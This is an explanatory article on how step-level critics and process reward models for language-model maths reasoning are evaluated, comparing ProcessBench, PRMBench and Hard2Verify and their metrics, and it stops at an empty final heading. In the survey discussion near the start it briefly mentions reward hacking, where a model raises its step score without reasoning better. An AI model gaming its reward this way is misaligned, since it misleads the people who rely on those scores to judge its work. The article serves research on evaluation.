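# Evaluating process supervision and self-critique in language model reasoning

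## Reasoning steps, critics and the basic scores

Large language models often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. The steps and the answer together are the model's reasoning trace, or trace. A trace lets a reader check the steps as well as the answer, which matters because a trace can contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer. Some recent models also write judgments of their own steps, so evaluating these models involves assessing both the reasoning and the judgments. Most of the available methods come from a setting in which two separate models wrote the reasoning and the judgments.

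Here is a small problem to work with. A shop sells pens in packs of six. Mia buys four packs and gives away a third of her pens. How many does she keep? Suppose a model writes:

1. Four packs of six make 24 pens.
2. A third of 24 is 6, so Mia gives away 6.
3. 24 − 6 = 18, so she keeps 18.

The right answer is 16. Step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong. Step 3 is hard to judge because the subtraction is correct but starts from a wrong number. In *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of human-annotated maths solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask only for the earliest wrong step, because the correctness of later steps is debatable.

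### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision trains or checks a model using only its final answer. Here the answer is 18 instead of 16, so the whole trace counts as wrong. Process supervision judges each step, so it locates the error in step 2. This takes much more work, because somebody has to read step 2, whereas a program can compare 18 with 16.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a natural-language task. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one wrong step. For example, one model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days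 if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice per outing. It correctly reached six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get 12, the correct answer.

One of their models learned by imitating human-written solutions, which is a form of process supervision. Another learned only from whether its final answers matched. Final-answer error was nearly the same, at 22.3% for the imitator and 23.5% for the outcome-trained model, but trace error was 11.4% for the imitator and 19.8% for the other. The trace error figures are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters saw one, the rates fall to 4.8% and 7.9%; if one rater is enough, they rise to 18.0% and 31.7%. The imitator has lower trace error under either rule, but how much lower is unclear.

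The same team also trained reward models, which score candidate solutions so that a system can pick the best one or learn from the scores. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns to predict, at every step, whether the finished solution will have the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict whether the steps so far are right. For the PRM's labels, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions. Surprisingly, the ORM agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They also warn that this result may be specific to their domain, since in maths a wrong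 step seldom leads to a right answer.

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI returned to the question in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with a stronger base model, harder problems and far more labels. They had people mark each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral reserved for ambiguous steps. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset. The solutions are not a random sample, because the team mostly showed labellers "convincing" failures, which were solutions with wrong final answers that their current best PRM rated highly. Labelling of a solution usually stopped at the first negative step.

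To test a reward model, they sampled many solutions per problem, had the reward model pick one, and graded its final answer. The system solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems when the PRM picked, and the PRM beat the ORM regardless of how many solutions it had to choose from. On recent school and competition exams in maths, physics and chemistry, the PRM's picks were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote among the sampled answers.

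The two reward models had trained on different data, so that comparison was not clean. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using their large PRM instead of people to supply the labels. Process supervision again did better. The OpenAI team attributes the DeepMind team's near tie on final answers to the amount of supervision. Their curves suggest that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that process supervision pulls ahead as step labels accumulate. That fits both sets of results, though the curves are based on model-generated labels.

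A later survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), finds that PRMs often beat ORMs at choosing among candidate solutions or steering a search. The advantage is less clear when the scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, because step scores can be noisy enough that a model learns to raise its score without reasoning better, known as reward hacking.

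### What a critic produces

A critic is any model, or any role that a model plays, that judges steps or solutions. Its judgment is the critique.

A PRM is a critic that usually outputs just a number. In the OpenAI version, the PRM reads a solution in a single pass and predicts each step's label at the end of that step. A step's score is the predicted probability of "positive", and the solution's score is the product of its step scores. If the three pen steps received 0.97, 0.08 and 0.30, the solution would score about 0.02. Because the scores are multiplied, a long, sound solution can score well below a short one. For example, twenty steps at 0.98 each come to 0.67. To turn a step's score into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold below which the step is rejected.

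Two PRMs can also predict different things. Liu and colleagues distinguish models that estimate whether a step is correct from models that estimate its value, which is the probability that a solution will end in the right answer after reaching that step. The remark "24 is two dozen" would be correct but wouldn't improve Mia's chances of a right answer. An error that the model nearly always corrects two lines later would still have a high value.

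Generative critics write a reason first and then a verdict: "A third of 24 is 8, not 6. Incorrect." A general-purpose language model can do this when prompted, and developers also train models specifically for it. In the head-to-head comparisons that the survey collects, generative critics typically beat score-only critics built on the same base model, at least in some reasoning scenarios, but they take more computation. The written reason shows a reader what the critic objected to, but the scores below do not measure whether that reason is right. A critic could correctly reject step 2 while claiming that Mia bought five packs, and a score based only on verdicts would still give it full credit.

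### Four arrangements

In post hoc verification, the familiar arrangement, one model writes the complete pen solution and a different model then judges it. PRM800K and ProcessBench were built for this setup. The critic receives the whole solution, including the final answer of 18, but its verdict comes too late to affect step 3.

A model can also judge its own finished work in a second pass. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this self-verification. The model receives the problem again with its own answer, reasons about it, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". The timing is the same as before, but the critic now has the solver's weaknesses, so a model that took a third of 24 to be 6 the first time may well do so again.

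In joint generation, a model alternates steps and critiques within one output. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a small model to follow each step with a short justification and a score of 1 or 0. On the pen problem, such a model might write step 2, then "a third of 24 is 8, not 6" and a score of 0, before writing step 3, which can therefore start from 8. Later steps build on the critique, which helps the model solve the problem but makes its reasoning harder to evaluate.

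Finally, a model may check itself without being asked for a verdict: "A third of 24 is 6. Wait, let me check. Three eights are 24, so it's 8." *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024) describes this as the "self-talk" format of OpenAI's o1 model. To see how common it is, Lu and colleagues searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "reconsider". They found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A keyword search detects that a model stopped to check but not what it concluded, so "wait, yes, that's right" counts the same as "wait, that's wrong". Because the verdict isn't marked, a person or another model has to read the passage and decide what the model concluded before the check can be scored.

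### Counting verdicts

We assume for now that we know whether each step is correct. If a critic gives a verdict on every step, each step falls into one of four groups: correct and accepted, correct and rejected, wrong and accepted, or wrong and rejected. The basic scores are ratios of the counts in these groups.

- Acceptance accuracy is the number of correct steps accepted, divided by all correct steps. Papers call it Corr. or the true positive rate.
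- Error detection rate is the number of wrong steps rejected, divided by all wrong steps. Papers call it Err. or the true negative rate.
- Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of those two. With A for acceptance accuracy and D for error detection rate, it equals 2AD / (A + D).
- Flag precision is the number of wrong steps rejected, divided by all steps rejected.
- Error base rate is the number of wrong steps, divided by all steps.

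The same formulas also work for whole answers. The next example has four invented critics and 100 steps, 10 of which are wrong, so the error base rate is 10%.

| Critic | Correct accepted | Correct rejected | Wrong accepted | Wrong rejected | Plain accuracy | Acceptance accuracy | Error detection rate | Balanced F1 | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
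| Rejects everything | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Lenient | 81 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 87% | 90% | 60% | 72% | 40% |
| Strict | 63 | 27 | 1 | 9 | 72% | 70% | 90% | 79% | 25% |

The critic that accepts everything has the best plain accuracy of the four but finds no errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) warns that the same can happen with people, since a rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time is 90% accurate. The ordinary F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does not fix this. With correct steps as the class to find, the accept-everything critic has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 95%. Its balanced F1 is zero because it finds no errors. Many papers call the balanced version just "F1", and Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) added the word "balanced" in *Hard2Verify* to avoid confusion.

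Some critics come close to this degenerate case. In tests on hard competition maths, Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced F1 of 18.4% on individual steps, while the plain average of its two rates was 54.3%. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones.

Under balanced F1, a critic that flips a coin for each step gets 50%, because it accepts half the correct steps and rejects half the wrong ones. This is far above Llama-3.3-70B's score, even though that model's verdicts carry a little information. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for executable checkers of AI agents' work, avoids this problem by adding the two rates and subtracting 100. On that scale, coin-flipping and both constant critics get 0, Llama-3.3-70B would get about 9, and the lenient and strict critics in the table would get 50 and 60.

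Neither summary score accounts for the consequences of acting on the critic's flags. The strict critic has the higher balanced F1, but three out of four of its flags fall on correct steps. If each flag takes a mathematician ten minutes to check, or if false flags make a model rewrite correct steps, the lenient critic may be the better choice.

Flag precision also depends heavily on the error base rate. If the lenient critic behaves the same way on 100 steps of which 50 are wrong, it rejects 30 wrong steps and 5 correct ones. Its flag precision rises from 40% to 86%, while its acceptance accuracy, error detection rate and balanced F1 stay the same. About 73% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, compared with 58% in Hard2Verify, so a critic's flag precision on one dataset is a poor guide to its flag precision on the other.

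### Three separate questions

Evaluations in this field can test whether reasoning steps are right, whether critiques are right, or whether critiques help. The results are easy to misread because a good result on one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of how reasoning models learn with less human supervision, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) likewise evaluate a model's capability separately from the fidelity of the feedback on it.

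The early experiments already include one score of each kind. DeepMind's trace error measures the steps, and the 85% agreement between its ORM and the human step labels measures the critiques. OpenAI's 78.2% measures help, as it is how often the system gave a right answer when a PRM chose the answer. A PRM could choose well while misjudging many individual steps.

When one model both reasons and critiques, the two skills are hard to evaluate separately. Better reasoning leaves fewer errors to catch. If a sample of 100 steps contains only one error, the detection rate can only be 0% or 100%, and neither is a reliable estimate of how well the model detects errors. A correct critique also may not change the model's reasoning. For example, a model could write "a third of 24 is 8, not 6", mark step 2 as wrong, and then still subtract 6.

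## Benchmarks with human step labels

Scoring a critic's verdicts requires knowing which steps are wrong. The most direct way to find out is to have subject experts read the solutions. A gold step label is a human expert's verdict on a step that a benchmark treats as the truth. The main benchmarks that rely on such labels are ProcessBench, PRMBench and Hard2Verify. All three cover mathematics, but their scores aren't directly comparable because they differ in where the errors come from, which steps are labeled and what counts as an error.

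### ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems. Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, took the problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The critic receives a problem and a solution with numbered steps, and must identify the earliest wrong step or answer −1 if there is none.

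One of the problems asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model's solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°. It then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the sign flips, and gets 28° instead of 152°. The false identity is in step 2, counting from zero, so a critic earns credit only for answering 2, and an answer of 3 scores the same as −1.

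Because so much depends on the exact step, it matters how the solutions were divided into steps. Some of the twelve models put a break after every short remark, while others combined several inferences into one step. The team therefore removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. This altered the wording in fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team dropped any whose final answer changed.

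The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and had to pass an exam. They looked for miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing conditions or justifications. Many still hesitated on olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve, so the team gave them the reference solutions. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three had given the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. The team discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation.

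A critic's score is the balanced F1 of two percentages, the share of sound solutions for which it answers −1 and the share of flawed solutions for which it names the right step (its location rate). This is stricter than the usual F1 because a critic gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it names the wrong step.

OpenAI's o1-mini did best, with an average of 87.9 over the four problem sets. The open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. The team's own PRM, trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5, while five PRMs from other groups scored between 26.6 and 42.1. All the models except Qwen2-7B-Instruct, one of the weakest, did worse on both olympiad sets than on GSM8K.

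The comparison of QwQ with GPT-4o is uneven because the open models answered each case eight times and took a majority vote, while GPT-4o answered once. When QwQ gives a single answer per case, always choosing the most likely next word, its average falls to 49.1, well below GPT-4o's. That way of generating text may suit a reasoning model badly, so the lower figure may not be fair either.

### Right answers, wrong steps

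By design, half of the solutions in each problem set have the right final answer. Many of these still contain an error.

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions containing an error | Flawed solutions on which the first three experts agreed | Sound solutions on which the first three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
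| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The DeepMind team's remark that a wrong step in maths seldom leads to a right answer therefore holds for grade-school problems but fails at olympiad level. A missing justification also counts as an error, however, so the half of the Omni-MATH solutions with errors can include those where the model correctly guessed a pattern but never proved it, as well as those where two errors cancel out.

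These shares describe open models from 2024, and stronger models may do better. The discarded solutions probably contained a higher proportion of flawed work, because experts disagreed more often about flawed solutions than about sound ones. If so, the true shares are higher than those in the table.

These figures matter for anyone who trains a PRM on final answers alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) presents such a method, which assumes that every step is right if the answer is right. To test violations of this assumption, the researchers replaced 5% to 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct". They report that the resulting PRMs still performed well on ProcessBench. The range they tested includes the rate found on MATH, but the rates on the two olympiad sets are much higher.

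### How far the experts agreed

Disagreement among the experts limits how much a high ProcessBench score can show. On flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts gave the same answer 47.8% of the time. A fourth expert settled another 25.6%, and the remaining 26.6% needed a fifth. These numbers imply that about 79% of all votes on those solutions matched the final label, compared with about 87% on flawed GSM8K solutions.

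Both numbers overstate the experts' accuracy, because the experts' own votes determined the labels and the cases they could not settle were removed. Yet o1-mini's location rate was 74.8% on Omni-MATH and 88.9% on GSM8K, so in late 2024 a model already matched the labels about as well as a single expert did. When a critic scores above that level, it is hard to tell whether a few extra points reflect better judgment or a closer match to what most annotators happen to notice.

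Discarding solutions also makes the benchmark easier. If the 3,400 remaining solutions are what was left after 30% were discarded, roughly 1,450 were removed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these may include particularly hard problems, which may have been beyond their annotators. But a solution that five trained mathematicians disagree about will probably also be hard for a critic to judge, and it is the kind of case where someone might want a critic's help.

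For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers AI agents that use tools such as search, two experts reviewed each sequence of actions and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Their agreement rate before discussion was 89.1%. This method keeps the hard cases, but the consensus may just be the view of whoever argued best, and the resulting label looks as certain as one that nobody disputed. The 89.1% is not evidence that agents' steps are easier to judge than olympiad proofs, since the two benchmarks used different labels and different numbers of experts.

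### PRMBench

ProcessBench records where an error is but not what kind it is. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) test kinds of error separately. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include a chosen type of mistake. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. An average case has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

There are nine categories. Two cover wasted effort (redundant steps and circular reasoning). In four others, a false step contradicts a known fact, contradicts another step, uses a rule from another field that doesn't apply to the problem, or is stated with great confidence. One category has a missing condition, and another has a true statement subtly changed into a false one. The last contains different correct solutions to the same problem, to test whether a critic accepts them all.

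The step labels are human only in a weak sense, because they come from the rewriting and volunteers checked only a sample. Five volunteers reviewed 10% of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. If the unchecked cases are similar, up to about 500 of the 6,216 are defective. Three volunteers also took the test on 450 cases and scored 83.8, compared with 68.8 for the best models.

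An example from the paper shows how an injected error can differ from a natural one. The problem is to compute a product of four cosine terms. By step 6, the solution has correctly reduced it to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). Steps 8 to 13 then apply the formula for a sum of two sines, although the problem contains a product. Step 9 is labelled "wrong" even though it gives that formula correctly. Step 14, which correctly notes that the detour doesn't help, and step 15, which gives the right answer of 1/8, are also labelled "wrong". Step 16, labelled "right", includes a remark that the mistake did not change the value of x, which suggests that the error was injected. A critic that accepts step 9 because the formula is true loses credit for it, as Gemini 2.0 Thinking did.

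The categories for wasted effort raise a similar problem. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps do not affect correctness, yet a critic has to flag them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.6 on confidently stated falsehoods and 50.4 on redundancy, where it rejected only about 5% of the target steps. The redundancy score is weak evidence of whether the model can recognise a false step.

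PRMScore, the headline metric, combines two F1 scores, one for detecting correct steps and one for detecting wrong steps. The published figures match a plain average of the two. About 16% of the steps are wrong, so a coin flip for each step would score about 43, and accepting every step would score about 46. The paper, however, lists random guessing at 50 and remarks that some models do worse. Math-Shepherd, the lowest-scoring PRM, did poorly at 47.0, but that is slightly above both the coin-flip and accept-everything scores, so it isn't worse than chance.

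Song and colleagues also had thirteen PRMs pick the best of eight solutions to the same problem. Math-Shepherd, which was the worst of the thirteen at judging steps by PRMScore, came third at picking solutions. However, the PRMs' accuracies at picking all lay between 82.6% and 84.4%, so that ranking may mean very little. By contrast, *PRIME* (2026), a newer benchmark for verifiers in maths and engineering, reports a strong correlation between a verifier's score and how much a model improves when reinforcement learning uses that verifier. Whether a model that judges steps well is also useful in practice thus seems to depend on the benchmark and on the use.

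### Hard2Verify

By 2025 the models that wrote the solutions in ProcessBench were well behind the frontier. Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce released in October of that year, uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The 80 problems come from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition. Most ask for a proof, so a critic cannot just compare the final answer with one it remembers. Each model wrote one solution per problem and divided it into steps. The team removed unusable outputs, such as those with a few very long steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps.

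Fifty-two annotators worked on the solutions, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63, for a total of a little over 500 hours across all solutions. The description includes no agreement rate, so there is no equivalent of the table above. The annotators could use language models to help, and if they relied on them heavily, the labels may share some of the blind spots that the benchmark is meant to expose.

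The standard for labeling a step correct is strict. If a step uses a theorem, the theorem's conditions must hold and the solution must apply it properly. A claim that "the other case is similar" must be true. Under these rules, 42 of the 200 solutions are entirely correct, as calculated from the published percentages. Claude Sonnet 4 produced four of these correct solutions in 72 attempts.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics, including six PRMs, on three tasks: judging every step, judging the whole solution (correct only if every step is), and identifying the first error, as in ProcessBench. The table gives balanced F1 for some of the critics.

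| Critic | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Judging whole solutions is the most forgiving task, because a critic can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason and still get credit.

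When critics judge every step, the weak ones fail by accepting nearly everything. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 14% of the wrong ones, while GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and rejected 79% of the wrong ones. The errors missed by Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-ranking open model, included a general claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved for only a single value and a proof by cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 had left out a case.

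The scores also depend on how much reasoning a critic does. Switching gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning raised its score on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over up to 16 answers at the low setting brought almost no gain. Some models' errors are also easier to catch than others', and Claude Sonnet 4's were the easiest for every critic in this comparison. This difference makes the benchmark's results on models judging their own work harder to interpret.

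### Steps that follow an error

In the pen problem, the model wrongly took a third of 24 to be 6 and then wrote "24 − 6 = 18". ProcessBench gives that last step no label, because it marks only the first error. Under Hard2Verify's rules the step is wrong, because annotators were told not to give credit for valid work on a wrong number, which graders call "error carried forward". The PRMBench paper states no general rule for steps that follow an error. In its sine example, only the detour and the two steps after it are labeled "wrong".

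Hard2Verify's rule changes what its step scores measure. The 158 flawed solutions contain 780 wrong steps, or about five each. One wrong step in each solution is the first error, and the other 622, four-fifths of the total, come later. Many of these later steps may be sound reasoning from a false premise. A critic that spots the first error and rejects everything built on it gets those steps right with little extra checking, while a critic that misses the first error will probably miss the rest too. The 1,860 steps therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent steps would.

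Even the location of an error can be a matter of convention. If a proof omits a case, no sentence in it is false, and Hard2Verify's annotators mark the last step as wrong. A critic that flags the earlier step listing the cases has identified the flaw but gets no credit for locating it. The benchmarks also don't specify how to label a trace that makes an error and later corrects it.

### What the fall from 78.3 to 37.3 means

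On the first-error task, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, the best result for a PRM at the time, and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify. These critics may be unable to cope with harder mathematics, but the benchmarks differ in several ways besides difficulty, so the lower scores alone don't establish this.

The solutions in Hard2Verify come from much stronger models, whose mistakes may be subtler. About 79% of the solutions answer open-ended questions, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. Hard2Verify also requires stricter justification, so a true but poorly supported claim counts as an error. Its disputed cases went through further review, whereas ProcessBench dropped cases that its experts could not settle. Several people who built ProcessBench also built this PRM, and they may have had the benchmark in mind while developing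 it. The two scores are not enough to separate these causes. A fairer test of difficulty would apply one labelling rule to easy and hard problems solved by the same models.

The 37.3 is also uncertain because it depends on the threshold for rejecting a step. Pandit and colleagues chose thresholds using 100 of the benchmark's own 200 solutions. Their published percentages imply that they then scored this PRM on 100 solutions, 18 sound and 82 flawed. It accepted 10 of the 18 sound solutions and located the error in 23 of the 82 flawed ones. With only 18 sound solutions, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

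This uncertainty does not explain the fall, because a location rate of 28% would have limited the PRM's score to about 44 even if it had accepted all 18 sound solutions. However, small gaps between PRMs on Hard2Verify deserve little weight.

The choice of threshold can greatly change a PRM's score. In the main results of PRMBench, Skywork-PRM-7B scores 65.1 and accepts 88.5% of correct steps, but in a later analysis in the same paper it scores 36.2 and accepts 30.1%. Song and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but a different threshold would produce a similar one. The effect was smaller in ProcessBench, where Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for the two Skywork PRMs on the GSM8K cases and used it for every problem set. Choosing the best threshold for each set instead raised the 7B model's score from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench, and by less on the others. Tuning on the test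 data gives a PRM an advantage over a prompted critic, which has no threshold to tune, so the tuning does not explain why PRMs do poorly on these benchmarks.

### What a blind guess would score

Pandit and colleagues take 50 as the score for random guessing and describe the PRM's 37.3 as significantly below it. A baseline of 50 is correct for judging single steps or whole solutions, but it is too high for identifying the first error. Hard2Verify solutions average about nine steps, so a critic that flips a coin to decide whether there is an error, and then picks a step at random, has an acceptance rate of 50%, a location rate of about 5%, and a balanced F1 of about 10.

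A guesser could do slightly better by answering "no error" less often. If it gives that answer with probability p, and the solution has k steps, its score is the harmonic mean of p and (1 − p)/k. For k = 9.3 this peaks at about 12, when p is about 0.25. Errors cluster after the first few steps, so a guesser that used this pattern would score somewhat higher. Without it, the best expected score is about a third of the PRM's 37.3. Llama-3.3-70B, however, scores 2.5, below the guesser. It accepted 41 of the 42 sound solutions but located the error in only 2 of the 158 flawed ones.

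### Asking for every step or for the first error

Another way to find the first error is to have a critic judge every step and take the first one it rejects. Pandit and colleagues compared this with asking for the first error directly. Of 23 prompted critics, 12 scored higher when they had to judge every step and 11 scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, and Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The rankings also changed, with Gemini moving from sixth to fourth and o4-mini from fourth to eighth.

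The team suggests that judging every step makes models, or at least strong ones, look more closely and so find errors better. Gemini's detailed figures don't support this. Its location rate was 52.5% when it was asked for the first error and 51.3% when it was asked about every step, while the share of sound solutions it accepted rose from 52% to 81%. Asking for the first incorrect step may bias a model toward reporting one. GPT-5 improved on both measures, with its location rate rising from 63% to 68%.

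Of the 23 critics, 19 accepted more sound solutions when they judged every step. This did not help Seed-OSS-36B, because the share of errors it located fell from 30% to 20%. The finding that weak critics accept nearly everything therefore depends partly on what they are asked to do. On ProcessBench, which asks for the first error, some weak critics accepted too much and others too little. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted at least 98% of the sound solutions in every problem set and located fewer than 8% of the errors, while Llama-3.1-8B accepted at most about 6% of the sound solutions.

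### Use in 2026

Some recent papers report results on these benchmarks in more detail. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), which uses ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, distinguishes a critic that accepts a flawed solution from one that rejects it but blames the wrong step. The usual score treats both the same, although the second critic is right to reject the solution. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) runs GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify and reports precision and recall for wrong steps. This precision is the flag precision that balanced F1 leaves out.

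The newest flagship models appear to have no published scores on ProcessBench, PRMBench or Hard2Verify, although a developer may have reported one outside a research paper. The detailed results above come from models of 2024 and 2025, so they don't show whether current models still miss the errors that GPT-5 missed. They also don't show how well any critic handles the mistakes of current models, because even Hard2Verify's solutions date from 2025. A new set of solutions would need new human labels, which would take around two and a half hours per proof, based on Hard2Verify's figures. Some researchers have used cheaper labels instead. GPT-4o labelled the 5,285 examples in the two first-error test sets in *SAPO* (2026), one for maths and one for code.

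## Why these benchmarks do not fit joint generation

ProcessBench, PRMBench and Hard2Verify test critics on finished solutions. Xu and colleagues, who trained a model for joint generation, argue in an appendix that existing benchmarks do not suit it because they assume gold step labels and a separate verifier that can see the full trace. A model that critiques its own steps as it writes them has none of these.

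Their conclusion is mostly right, but these reasons for it are weak. The better reasons follow from the model having to judge steps it wrote itself.

### Testing the stated reasons

A jointly trained model can still act as a separate verifier by judging another model's solution. Xu and colleagues tried this with ProcessBench, but their model, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, could not reliably give its answer in the required format. They think a larger model probably could. An evaluator could also avoid this format by pasting in each ProcessBench step where the model would normally write its own, and letting the model critique and score it before pasting in the next. The first score of 0 would mark the error. This test would be possible, though the model might do badly on steps so unlike its own.

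Many PRMs do not use the full trace, so access to it matters less than it seems. In Liu and colleagues' formula, a PRM scores a step from the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise defines the score as the probability that a step is correct given what precedes it, in a chain that may be incomplete. Some PRMs receive the whole solution at once, such as the one in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, which produces all its scores in a single pass. But its underlying language model reads from left to right, so the score for step 2 cannot depend on step 3. A joint critic has the same text available at each step, plus its own earlier critiques. Prompted critics such as GPT-4o do use the full trace, because they read to the end before answering and may take a strange final answer as evidence of an earlier error.

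Nobody has made gold labels for a new model's traces, but people could, even for traces in which the model revises its earlier reasoning. For DeltaBench, the dataset in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), human annotators labelled 1,236 long traces in maths, programming, science and general reasoning. For each section of a trace, they recorded whether it was useful, where any error first occurred, and whether it contained a correct reflection on earlier work.

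Labelling a joint model's steps by hand would take a lot of time. Xu and colleagues' published counts imply about 250 steps per trace on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems, and about 215,000 steps across all the traces on which they tested step critiques. At an assumed minute per step, labelling them all would take about 3,600 hours. A sample of 2,000 steps would take 33 hours and, at that model's error rate, would include roughly 380 wrong steps, enough for a rough estimate of the detection rate. The same ProcessBench labels can be used to test every critic, but a joint model writes new traces after each round of training, and those would need new labels.

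Xu and colleagues also call the existing metrics unsuitable, but they adopt balanced F1 from ProcessBench. They apply it to verdicts on individual steps and final answers instead of to the location of the first error.

### Errors that the model writes itself

A fixed benchmark tests every critic on the same errors. In joint generation, the errors depend on the model, so two models are tested on different errors, and so is one model before and after further training.

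Xu and colleagues' results on AIME 2024 show how much the test can change. They collected 240 attempts from each version of their model and scored its verdicts on its own final answers. After the initial training on example traces, only 63 attempts ended in a readable verdict, and 19 of those 63 answers (30%) were wrong. After the full training, 125 attempts did, and 58 of the answers (46%) were wrong. The model had become better at solving the problems, with 67 right answers instead of 44, but its critic now faced a higher share of wrong ones. The attempts that dropped out of the earlier test were probably on harder problems, since the usual reasons for an unreadable verdict were an overlong output or a formatting error. (The paper lists error rates of 27% and 28% for these two cases, which don't match its own counts.)

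The error rate for individual steps was much steadier, averaging 20.3% over five problem sets after the initial training and 19.1% after the full training. The base rate of errors therefore may not change much with training, but it could, so it is worth checking.

Balanced F1 depends on how hard the errors are to spot, even though it doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose model A makes mostly arithmetic slips and catches 80% of them, while model B rarely slips but often leaves a case out of a proof and catches 40% of these omissions. On their own traces, A looks like the better critic. But if B catches 95% of A's slips and A catches only 10% of B's omissions, B is better at finding both kinds of error. Real models' errors do differ in difficulty, as Claude Sonnet 4's errors in Hard2Verify were easier to catch than those of the other two models.

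A model can point out its own errors before the critique starts. In one of Xu and colleagues' traces, the problem is to find the chance that a lottery player matches all four numbers, given that she matches at least two. Late in the trace, the model suggests 1/15, which is wrong, and then adds "Wait, no" in the same step. The critique then rejects 1/15. If this step is labeled "wrong", the critic gets credit for repeating a doubt already in the step.

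### Critiques that change the next step

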